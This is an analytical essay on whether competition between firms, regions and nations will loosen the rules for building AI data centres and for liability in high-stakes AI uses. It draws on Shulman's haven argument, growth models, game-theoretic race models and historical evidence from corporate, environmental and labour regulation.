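# Competition between firms and nations, and the rules for building AI data centres and deploying AI where liability is high

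## The argument that competition will loosen the rules

Regulatory competition occurs when jurisdictions change their rules to attract or keep mobile firms and investment. Economists and lawyers have studied it for decades in company law, taxation and pollution control. In artificial intelligence, it concerns two sets of rules. Planning, environmental and electricity rules govern the construction of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Liability law and professional licensing govern uses such as driving, prescribing medicine or giving legal advice, where an error can injure someone or cause large losses and lead to a lawsuit.

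Several writers on AI predict that competition between firms, regions and nations will make such rules hard to sustain. They reason that advanced AI would bring so much wealth and military strength that some jurisdiction would become a regulatory haven, attracting the activity by permitting what others restrict, and that stricter governments would loosen their own rules to avoid falling behind. The result is a race to the bottom if every jurisdiction ends up with weaker rules than it would choose if the others held firm. Regulators could yield to this pressure, resist it, grant concessions in return for conditions, or agree common minimum rules with their rivals. The best course depends partly on how much of the prediction is right, which is hard to judge without knowing what the rules are and who controls them.

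### What a large data centre needs permission for

In the United States, many separate bodies can delay a data centre project. Project Bolt, a proposal in Pennsylvania, could cover 700 acres and cost $15 billion, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Because even a data centre that large occupies one compact plot, state and local authorities usually decide whether it can be built there. According to the law firm Reed Smith, local governments typically require land zoned for industrial or commercial use, and their planning authorities must approve a detailed site plan.

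States also issue most air permits, under the federal Clean Air Act. Nearly every data centre keeps backup generators, usually diesel, and these often need a permit before construction starts. Virginia had more than 660 data centres in November 2025 and listed 184 air permits for them, the vast majority for backup engines. Permits are harder to get for a site that generates its own main power. Legal Planet's *Data Center Permitting* (2025), by Berkeley law professor Dan Farber, describes the best-known dispute. Elon Musk's company xAI installed 35 portable gas turbines in a Memphis neighbourhood that already had heavy pollution. After a public controversy, the local authority issued a permit for 15 of them until 2027, with total pollution capped at 100 tons a year.

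Control over water is even more local. Public water systems supply about 97% of the water that US data centres use on site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). The main permission an operator needs is therefore often a service agreement with a municipality. An operator that wants to pump directly from a river or aquifer may need a state or local permit. Discharging used water into a stream requires a permit under the Clean Water Act, but most operators send it to a public treatment works instead. Filling a wetland generally requires approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, one of the few points at which an ordinary project deals with a federal agency.

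Before a large electricity user can draw power, it also needs a grid connection, or interconnection, which involves both approval and construction work. The grid operator or the local utility studies whether the new load would endanger reliability and what upgrades it would require. The federal government has no standard procedure for this. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. It left retail service, siting and rates to the states, as Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains. In October FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, to cut off large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC did so partly because it found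 that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction, Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

Electricity matters more than the other permissions because it usually takes longest. Developers can build a data centre faster than anyone can build a power plant to supply it, and the Congressional Research Service finds that they may therefore choose whichever source is available soonest, including on-site generators. The industry measures this wait as "time to power", the time from deciding to build until the site has the electricity to run. A jurisdiction that shortens it has something valuable to offer developers.

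No single American government can loosen all the rules on compute, because a president cannot rezone a county and a county cannot speed up the grid operator. In a small, centralised state, a few officials can make all of these decisions, which is partly why such a state is a plausible haven.

### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Unlike permits, which apply in advance, liability applies after someone has been injured. There are usually three possible defendants: the developer that trained the system, the deployer that put it into service (such as a hospital or taxi company), and the professional who relied on its output.

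Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it was careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave the test its best-known form, under which a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to prescribe, and a human check costing $50,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a $2 million injury from 6% to 1%. The check prevents an expected $100,000 of harm a year, so the hospital is negligent if it skips it. If the hospital does the check and a patient is injured anyway, it owes nothing and the patient bears the loss.

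Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. The hospital would still buy the check, since the check saves it money, but it would now also bear the remaining expected loss of $20,000 a year. If the AI saves the hospital less than the combined cost of the check and the remaining risk, the hospital will switch the AI off, even though under negligence it might have kept it running. Much of the argument over AI liability is about who should bear this remaining risk.

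American law applies both standards, depending on the defendant. A patient who sues a doctor must normally prove negligence, measured against what competent doctors do. Makers of defective products nominally face strict liability, but many states judge a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to a negligence test. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product. A plaintiff may also struggle to show what a developer did wrong when the fault lies in a model that nobody can read line by line. Defendants can also shift costs among themselves by contract, so the party sued may not be the one that pays.

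Governments can loosen liability rules without changing the rules for building data centres. They can cap damages, move from strict liability to negligence, or create a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. A firm generally cannot escape liability by moving its data centre, because a developer that trains a model abroad and sells it in a strict country can usually still be sued where the injury occurs.

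### Firms, regions and nations

The phrase "AI race" covers three contests with different prizes. In one, firms compete for customers and for the lead in capability. They do not write public rules, but they can lobby and cut their own precautions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured poll of experts) with 272 participants, defines competitive dynamics as developers or states racing for strategic or economic advantage and so raising the risk that they release unsafe systems. One anonymous participant wrote that race dynamics contribute directly to more lobbying for deregulation. This is a single opinion, but it identifies how competition between companies can affect legislation. The study also describes an opposing pressure on developers, who have reason to avoid an AI accident like the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania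 because the public and regulators would turn on the whole industry.

Regions compete for investment and tax revenue. A company that could build on either side of a state border can credibly threaten to leave, and companies make such threats at every scale. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with minimal oversight, a claim that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines critically. But when a data centre is built in Ohio instead of Virginia, Virginia loses revenue without any loss of compute to the United States. A national legislature can also end competition between regions through preemption, which means passing a law that overrides regional ones.

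The prediction that competition will loosen the rules is strongest for competition between nations. Nations have no legislature above them. They also worry about each other's strength, so a rival's gain can frighten a government even if no firm has moved. Evidence from counties bidding for data centres does little to support or weaken the prediction for nations.

Competition also affects the two kinds of rule differently. A data centre can serve customers in another country, so a jurisdiction with strict rules may lose the investment while its customers can still buy the service. Driverless taxis have to operate where the passengers are. If a city bans them, its residents go without, and any pressure to lift the ban comes from people who have seen the service elsewhere and want it.

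### The argument in four premises

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher with a large influence on thinking about advanced AI, gave the clearest short statement of the haven argument in June 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had asked how the world could build power plants and factories hundreds of times faster than now when rich countries already restrict building so tightly. Shulman's answer rests on four premises:

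1. AI that could replace most human labour would multiply economic output.
2. At least one jurisdiction would permit the construction this requires.
3. Growth could continue from there, so that a permissive minority could realise most of the gain.
4. Stricter governments, seeing lost income and military danger, would relax their own rules.

The rest of the argument depends on how much AI could multiply output. Shulman thinks the world economy could double in well under a year, compared with roughly every fifteen years today. He uses physics to estimate an upper limit. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts, and harvesting 5% to 10% of it would give each of eight billion people more than a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if machines matched its efficiency, that could power at least 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI labour per person. The calculation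 doesn't estimate how close an economy would get to this limit or how soon.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use growth models to examine the same premise. They define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% in a year, and judge it about as likely as not this century if AI can do most or all of the work in the economy. A reader who puts the odds much lower has reason to give less weight to the conclusions that depend on this premise. Shulman himself observed in 2024 that AI had not yet meaningfully changed the balance of power between states.

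The second premise is modest, which makes it hard to deny. Shulman accepts that legal limits on building are costly, pushing house prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But he points to China and Dubai, where whole cities were built quickly, and to the United Arab Emirates' long effort to develop a non-oil economy by offering businesses favourable conditions. He thinks that if the United States were turning down incomes of a million dollars per person, and the Emirates could multiply their own incomes a hundredfold by allowing the construction, the Emirates would allow it.

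A country willing to be a haven would still need advanced AI chips, and Shulman mentions elsewhere in the interview that the United States and its partners control their export. As long as a handful of countries control the supply, they can influence which others become havens. The Emirates' freedom to set looser rules than the United States would therefore depend partly on American export policy.

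Shulman bases the third premise on physical growth. An automated economy could expand first at home, then through trading partners, then onto the oceans and into space, so a majority of countries would not have to consent at the start. The fourth premise gets the least support. Shulman says only that he would expect the sight of a booming haven to encourage change in more restrictive places. He adds that unlimited cheap AI lawyers and administrators would make paperwork easier. That is true, but it suggests that construction could speed up without a government loosening its rules, because complying would cost less.

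Erdil and Besiroglu list three ways regulation could stop the growth. Governments could restrict or tax large training runs, bar AI from certain work, such as in hospitals and courtrooms, without adequate human supervision, or use intellectual property law to withhold training data. They add that fear of liability could slow growth without any new law, because it makes firms reluctant to let AI work unsupervised.

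They think limits on training runs above about 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) would be enforceable for some time, because runs of that size need conspicuous facilities. But as software improves, the same result takes less compute. They cite estimates from computer vision that the compute needed halves every nine to sixteen months. At those rates, ten halvings would take between seven and a half and thirteen years and cut the requirement about a thousandfold. A system that once needed 10^27 operations would then need about 10^24, and a regulator would have to watch far smaller sites. The estimates are uncertain and come from one branch of AI, but the trend matters for permits of every kind, since large data centres are easy to regulate because of their size.

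Erdil and Besiroglu's model also gives a rough estimate of how much keeping AI out of some occupations would limit output. If a fraction f of tasks stays closed to AI while machines perform the rest almost without limit, and people and other resources move to the closed tasks, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). Here ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of one task holds up the others. With ρ = −2, a severe bottleneck, output still rises eightfold if law and custom reserve a quarter of all tasks for humans. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore do not expect such bans to prevent explosive growth.

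By the same formula, output in a country that reserved only a tenth of tasks would rise about 32-fold, four times as much as in the stricter country. Both would be far richer than before, but if they had started equal, the stricter country's economy would be a quarter the size of its rival's. The formula does not predict whether the stricter country's voters would mind this gap, but its military leaders probably would.

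Unlike the other brakes, fear of liability needs no international coordination. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that if AI became so unsafe that firms lost money by deploying it, slowing down would be in those firms' own interest. Liability law turns harm to strangers into a loss for the firm. A government that keeps strict liability can therefore slow risky deployment at home whatever other countries do, and a firm that wants to deploy faster has a strong reason to ask for that law to change.

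They judge regulation "unlikely" to block explosive growth, a word they define as a probability of 10% to 33%. They are forecasting that rules will fail to hold growth down to historical rates for several decades. That would still come true if governments tightened their rules considerably and growth exploded anyway, or after a delay, so it is not quite a forecast that rules will loosen.

Their main historical case has the same gap. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial lead. Smugglers carried out machines, blueprints and people anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans as futile. This is good evidence that valuable technology leaks, but much weaker evidence that competition loosens safety rules at home. In 1833, even as foreign mills were catching up, Parliament barred most textile mills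 from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors to enforce the law.

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Sceptics of the prediction often cite civilian nuclear power, a useful technology that many governments regulated almost to a standstill. Shulman, like Erdil and Besiroglu, replies that advanced AI would resemble nuclear weapons more than nuclear power stations.

Shulman holds that nuclear power was potentially cheap and already much safer than fossil fuels when regulators imposed requirements that made it uncompetitive in most places. Germany and Japan turned against it after the Fukushima accident of 2011, while France kept it and gets a large share of its electricity from it at low cost. In his account, each country could make this choice alone because the stakes were low. A country without reactors paid somewhat more for electricity and had more air pollution. France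 could not export its nuclear electricity worldwide at a tenth of the price of fossil fuel, so its decision to allow nuclear power put little pressure on other countries. No country lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian nuclear plants. Shulman says much the same about genetically modified crops.

A state that went without nuclear weapons risked its survival, and no other weapon was a close substitute. The great powers built them, and others relied on alliances with nuclear states for protection. Arms control slowed the spread but did not stop it. Erdil and Besiroglu take this partial coordination, with its many gaps, as their baseline for AI regulation. They expect AI to offer both that kind of military advantage and an economic gain far beyond anything nuclear energy promised. Shulman adds that the gain would spread beyond the country that first allowed it.

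The two economists returned to the comparison with a co-author in Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), *The future of AI is already written*, which argues that a technology is easier to restrict when it has substitutes. People can restrict nuclear energy with little loss because coal, gas and hydroelectric power do nearly the same job. Attempts to forgo a technology fail, they argue, when it has no substitute and offers quick, overwhelming advantages. They cite the printing press and the US government's failed attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Human cloning is a possible counterexample, since the world has so far refused it. They reply that cloning would take many decades to give any country an edge, so the refusal has not been properly tested. The three write as the company Mechanize, which aims to automate all jobs, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice. Drago (2025),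 in *Technocalvinism*, replied that such total determinism is wrong and that societies can still influence which technologies develop first.

The history of nuclear weapons supports the prediction less than it appears to, though they are a reasonable model for AI that could decide a war. Eighty years after the first bomb, nine states have them. Most governments that could have built them chose an ally's protection or a treaty instead, and a middling power might likewise keep its rules on AI and rely on an ally's data centres. The spread of the bomb also did not lead governments to relax their domestic controls. Even the states that most wanted warheads kept private citizens from obtaining plutonium. A government can compete and regulate at the same time, particularly if it develops the technology itself or through a few firms that it watches closely.

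The analogy also fits building compute much better than it fits uses of AI where liability is high. A country without AI prescribing or driverless taxis still has doctors and drivers. They may be slower, more expensive or even more dangerous, but no state becomes defenceless by relying on them. The test that Barnett and colleagues propose would place today's AI in medicine and transport closer to nuclear power, which countries did hold back one by one. The pressure to relax liability rules has to come instead from patients and passengers, from companies, or from a belief that experience in hospitals and on roads builds a national lead.

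### Would richer people and frightened governments slow down?

Wiblin raised another objection with Shulman. A few doublings into the boom, people would be ten or a hundred times richer and would have far more to lose. Safety is something of a luxury good, so they would want more of it. They would also see the world change every couple of months and want it to slow down. Better technology might let states check that others were keeping their promises, so governments could agree to give up some income for a more gradual transition.

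Shulman granted most of this. He said that fixed election cycles become absurd at the speeds he has in mind, as if a British prime minister elected in 1800 were still in office because the next election had not come round. Even someone strongly in favour of growth might prefer an economy that doubles every year to one that doubles every month. But he thinks one government cannot make itself safer by slowing down alone, because the fear of rapid change is also a reason to keep going, since watching a rival go through the boom first would be more frightening. He also expects voters to resist a long halt once they believe that more growth would soon cure diseases that are killing people.

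He considers the military motive the most powerful, but it is also where he leaves the most room for a different outcome. He thinks a significant slowdown would be possible if the great powers could agree on limits that calmed their fear of each other. He has "reasonable hope" that the world would not go at literally the maximum speed, but doubts that it would hold growth back drastically. He declined to give a probability, saying that he would happily argue over whether the chance of a regulatory slowdown was 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%. But he rejects the argument that local opposition to new housing shows that states would forgo something like an industrial revolution.

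This reply is hard to reconcile with the haven argument, in which any small state willing to build can start the boom. An agreement among great powers would then be enough only if they could also hold the havens back. They could do so for a time by controlling chips, since a haven without chips has only land and electricity to offer. The whole prediction depends partly on how long that control would last. Formal models of races, which make each side's fear and information explicit, show when an agreement among great powers can hold.

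### From prediction to policy

Those who predict that competition will loosen the rules draw different lessons about what regulators should do. Shulman argues that if AI capability came to double every few months, governments would have no time to design rules after the danger became plain. He thinks states that want the option of regulating should set up systems for tracking advanced chips, with supporting treaties and enforcement, years ahead. He also favours making deals while it is still unclear who would win, because each bloc would dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy being supreme. Erdil and Besiroglu write that restrictions on AI "may well be prudent", though they doubt the restrictions would hold. Barnett and colleagues want to hasten full automation, which they think is both inevitable and good.

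To turn the forecast into a policy, a regulator has to make at least two more judgements. The first is how much harm a rule prevents while it lasts. Even Barnett and colleagues allow that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible where forgoing it is not, and Shulman thinks it would make an enormous difference whether AI took over most economic activity in twenty years or in two. A rule that is certain to fall eventually could still be well worth having. The second is whether the regulator's choice changes the outcome or only the location. A county that turns away a data centre may only move it elsewhere. The United States may be able to change the outcome because it has influence over the supply of chips, and a hospital regulator who requires a doctor to sign each AI prescription protects local patients whatever the Emirates build.

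## When competition weakens rules and when it strengthens them

A small game with invented numbers shows what determines whether competition weakens or strengthens rules. Two neighbouring jurisdictions, Northland and Southland, each choose strict or loose rules for data centres. Investors split 10 units of investment evenly if the rules match and put all of it in the looser jurisdiction if they differ. Strict rules prevent all harm. A jurisdiction with loose rules causes 6 units of harm, say from dirty generators, and the wind carries half of it over the border.

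If both stay strict, each ends up with 5. If only Northland loosens, it gets all 10 units of investment but suffers 3 units of harm, and ends up with 7. Southland gets no investment and also suffers 3 units of harm, so it ends up with −3. If both loosen, they share the investment, but each suffers 3 units of harm from its own sites and 3 from its neighbour's, and ends up with −1.

Northland therefore does better by loosening whatever Southland does, which economists call a dominant choice. The same is true for Southland, so both loosen. Each ends up at −1 when it could have had 5 if neither had loosened, and neither gains any investment. The table shows Northland's result in this version and in two others that each change one assumption.

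| Rules | Investment moves, harm crosses the border | Investment moves, all harm stays local | Investment cannot move, harm crosses the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only Northland loose | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Only Southland loose | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Both loose | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Staying strict becomes the dominant choice if all the harm stays where it arises or if investors cannot move. When investors can move, loosening always brings a government 5 extra units, so it loosens if it expects to suffer less than 5 units of the harm itself.

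Local harm does not guarantee strict rules, however. With 14 units of investment at stake instead of 10, loosening brings in 7, which outweighs the full 6 of harm, and both governments loosen again. Shulman's haven argument amounts to saying that AI makes the gains from loosening too large for any ordinary harm to outweigh. But he also expects loose rules to create wealth as well as move it between jurisdictions. If loose rules added 8 units to each economy, then with the original 10 units at stake, two loose jurisdictions would have 7 each instead of 5. Both governments would loosen their rules and be better off.

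### Races between AI developers

In that game, nobody is ahead and rules can be set at only two levels. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models AI developers that differ in ability and can choose any level of safety. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

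A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to everyone else, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the cut also makes the team's AI more likely to fail if it wins, which it already had a one-in-n chance of doing, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or never start if μ is at least en.

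More teams make this worse because each has a smaller chance of winning anyway, and so has less to lose from an unsafe victory. Knowledge adds to the danger too. A team that learns it is weak will cut safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay in front. Setting μ = 2 in the formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
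|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

An exception is that extra teams lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. But the harm from open information is a problem for anyone who hopes rivals will restrain each other, since rivals can hardly do that without knowing what the others have.

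*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm is past a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Each firm watches the other, so one that speeds up can expect its rival to follow. If firms can hide their progress for a while, a firm that cheats builds a bigger lead before its rival responds, and restraint becomes harder to sustain.

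The two results differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose only once, so no team can respond to what another does. Governments revise their rules over years and can see each other's changes, so on this point the newer model seems closer to their situation. In that model, when the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not, and when the risk is high the reverse holds. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

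Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how a common rule could affect a race between three AI labs. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common rule, the labs take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With a common limit on the share of compute that goes into capability research, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the size of the improvement is an illustration, not a forecast. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds all three.

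Limiting compute itself may work less well. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share they put into speed. But when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can reduce the danger, because they spend some of the extra on safety. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda concludes that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". Under this model, a government that holds up data centre permits to make AI safer could either reduce the danger or increase it.

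### How long the race lasts

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race between developers to ask when a safety rule would leave them better off. The race consists of a series of development steps. Developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and move at speed 1, while those who ignore them pay nothing and move at a higher speed, s. Each step brings a modest income, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that is unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p, and monitors may also catch it at any step and wipe out that step's income. Over time, developers copy whoever is doing best.

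In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income. Two unsafe developers reach and share the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but they lose it with probability p. Safety is therefore better for the pair when (1 − p) × s < 1, or equivalently when p > 1 − 1/s.

When developers copy the most successful one, safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is much higher. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. A safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. In total, the unsafe developer wins three times as much before allowing for its speed (s) and risk (p), so safe behaviour spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

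If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers gain from speed, and a safety rule would leave them worse off. Above 78%, they behave safely without a rule. A rule helps only between the two thresholds, where all developers would prefer safety but each would lose out by choosing it alone. With more than two teams, this middle range grows, and the range where developers behave safely without a rule disappears.

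Part of the advice reverses when the race is long. If the prize is very distant, developers care more about their regular income and mostly protect it by staying safe. The chance of getting caught matters more than the speed gained by cutting corners. At low levels of risk, developers may even be more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should then encourage risk-taking.

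Both conclusions depend on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. The case for encouraging risk carries over to driving or medicine only if the firm pays for the harm it does to other people, as it would under strict liability.

People also race for reasons that have little to do with these thresholds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired volunteers chose between safe steps and faster, unsafe ones. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. In a further analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent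 had just made one, which raised the odds by 80% to 90%. Falling behind also seemed to make people less careful. The researchers had not planned this further analysis in advance, and volunteers playing for small sums are a poor guide to how finance ministers behave. Still, the results fit the idea that a rival's visible move can loosen rules even when the danger at home has not changed.

### Delaware, California and Brussels

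Lawyers were debating whether competition between governments weakens rules long before AI. Delaware has about a million people, yet it is the legal home of most of America's largest companies. A company can incorporate there without moving any employees. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused the state of leading a race for the bottom. He argued that because managers choose where to incorporate, Delaware earned its fees by favouring them over shareholders, and he called for federal minimum standards. Ralph Winter, a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company governed by law that served shareholders badly. Managers who needed to raise money would then have a reason to choose law that served shareholders well, he argued, and Delaware would have a reason to supply it.

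Later evidence mostly favours Winter. Eldar and Magnolfi (2020), in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, studied where firms incorporated between 1995 and 2013. They found that most firms disliked laws that shield managers from takeovers or liability, and estimated that Delaware would lose significant business by adopting such laws. Nevada did attract more incorporations, but this was because of small firms' preferences.

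Winter's reply works because investors, whom bad law would hurt, also set the share price. People who live beside a gas turbine have no comparable way to penalise the company for a bad location. By Winter's logic, competition should serve investors in AI companies better than it serves the companies' neighbours.

Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, published the best-known attack on the race-to-the-bottom theory in environmental law in 1992, and defended it in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997). He treats a state as a seller of the right to locate there, and asks why competition among states should be different when competition among sellers usually benefits everyone. He then turns to a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which places compete for capital through taxes and pollution limits. More capital raises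 wages, and residents accept more pollution only as long as the extra wages are worth it to them. In the model, the resulting standards are the best available for society as a whole.

Revesz accepts that real competition can depart from this ideal, but he argues that the resulting rules can be too lax, if a firm has market power, or too strict, if a state does. Both kinds of power exist in AI, where a few very large companies are looking for sites and a few regions have spare electricity. He adds that national pollution standards would not end the competition, because states would still compete through taxes or other rules.

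He makes an exception for harm that crosses borders, which he calls a compelling reason for federal rules. But the rules have to address that harm directly. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited pollution in the air near the ground, and states could meet the limits by letting plants build taller chimneys, which sent the pollution elsewhere. The number of American chimneys taller than 500 feet rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985.

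The law professor Peter Swire replied in 1996 that he expected significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum standards. He also described the opposite problem, in which local opposition keeps out worthwhile projects. Suppose a data centre would bring benefits worth 5 to each of two counties, wherever it was built, and do 6 worth of harm to the county that hosts it. The counties would gain 4 between them, but the host would lose 1, so each would want the other to host it and it may never be built. For this kind of project, competition between local governments makes the rules too strict.

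The arguments so far concern firms choosing where to locate. Firms also need customers, and the political scientist David Vogel showed in *Trading Up* (1995) that this need can raise standards. His main example was car exhaust emissions. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country and later let other states copy them. Carmakers could not give up the Californian market, so they built cleaner cars, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's level. Vogel called this the California effect.

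The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a global version, the Brussels effect, in a 2020 book. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, a firm that faces many sets of rules complies with the strictest set everywhere and then lobbies other governments to adopt it. The firm has paid to comply and wants its competitors to pay too. For this to happen, Bradford argues, the market must be large, its regulators must be able and willing to be strict, and the rule must apply to something that cannot leave, such as consumers. Making a separate version for the strict market must also cost the firm more than applying the strict rule everywhere.

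AI products can meet these conditions, but data centres mostly do not. Revesz makes a related distinction between rules about a product and rules about how a firm makes it. Goods made under very different factory rules can compete in the same market. The European Union (EU) can set rules for any chatbot sold to Europeans, but its planning law has no effect on a data centre in Texas that runs the chatbot. To change that, the EU would have to make market access depend on how the company built and powered the data centre.

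American states often settle on rules between the strictest and the loosest. The law professor William Magnuson, in *The Race to the Middle*, attributes this partly to companies, which prefer rules that are familiar and compatible across states. States also favour mainstream rules to reduce the risk of federal intervention.

### What happened to labour and environmental standards

In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) reviewed research on labour, the environment, company law and finance. They argue that a regulatory race occurs only if firms move across borders because of differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions rarely hold. More often, politics within each jurisdiction produces a patchwork of rules. Where rules do converge, the usual reason is imitation or deliberate agreement.

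The best test for a race to the bottom is whether states respond asymmetrically, relaxing their own regulation when competitors are more lenient but doing nothing when competitors are stricter. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested for this pattern in how American states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States did respond to the states they compete with for investment, but their responses did not show this asymmetry. The political science site Good Authority cited the result as a reason to doubt fears of a race to the bottom.

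In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of state enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and found the lopsided response that Konisky's earlier study had not. In mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents. The newer study covers more than twice as many years but only two kinds of regulation, so it doesn't prove that such races are general, though it does weaken any claim that they never happen.

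In both studies, the federal government had written minimum rules for the whole country, and states still competed by enforcing them less. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards*, report a similar pattern across 135 countries over 17 years. When other countries cut their labour standards, a country tended to cut its own, and the link was clearer for enforcement than for the laws. The same correlation means that improvements can spread too.

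The work on labour and pollution therefore supports a modest version of the prediction. Governments respond to their competitors, sometimes by becoming more lenient. Much of the change is in inspections and penalties, while the statute stays the same. None of these studies involves a prize nearly as large as the one Shulman has in mind.

### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

Drug companies gain a great deal from being first to market, but they generally do not compete by testing their drugs less. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, thought the most plausible explanation was that drug makers already bear much of the cost of a safety failure. Regulators can refuse to approve a drug, injured patients can sue, and doctors and customers can avoid a company with a bad record. Together these pressures set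 a minimum level of safety that companies have to meet while they compete.

Competition is less likely to weaken a rule when firms must comply with it to sell in a market, wherever they are based. A drug maker can move its factory to Ireland or Singapore, but it still needs to complete trials and get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration to sell to American patients.

Askell and colleagues expected the same pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and often the company that made it cannot either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A disaster might also cost far more than the company is worth. If a firm worth $10 billion caused $100 billion of damage, even strict liability could make it pay for only a tenth, so it would take too little care to prevent the damage. They also thought AI companies could relocate fairly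 easily, so strict national rules might set off competition between countries instead of making development safer.

These weaknesses affect some uses of AI more than others. An AI system that prescribes drugs treats identifiable patients in a place with courts and a medical regulator, so it is much like a drug. A developer training a very powerful model faces fewer of these constraints, because the worst outcomes could be too large for any court to remedy.

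### Conditions to look for in real cases

Any claim that competition has loosened a rule depends on whether the activity could have gone elsewhere. A company's threat to leave is weak evidence, because companies can threaten to leave without intending to. Stronger evidence is whether comparable firms have moved, and whether they did so because of the rule or because the other site had electricity sooner. A company can easily relocate a planned data centre, but it is almost impossible to move one after construction, so governments are likely to compete hardest over initial approvals and tax breaks. They have more power over rules that apply once the data centre is running, unless they have promised not to change those rules.

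The harms from a single data centre can fall on very different groups of people. Its noise affects only the neighbourhood, but it may raise electricity bills across a whole region. If a model trained there contributed to a global catastrophe, the host county would suffer only a tiny fraction of the damage. County officials competing for the site may therefore weigh the noise quite accurately but give almost no weight to the risk of catastrophe. A national government takes more of the harm into account, but it too will undercount harm abroad.

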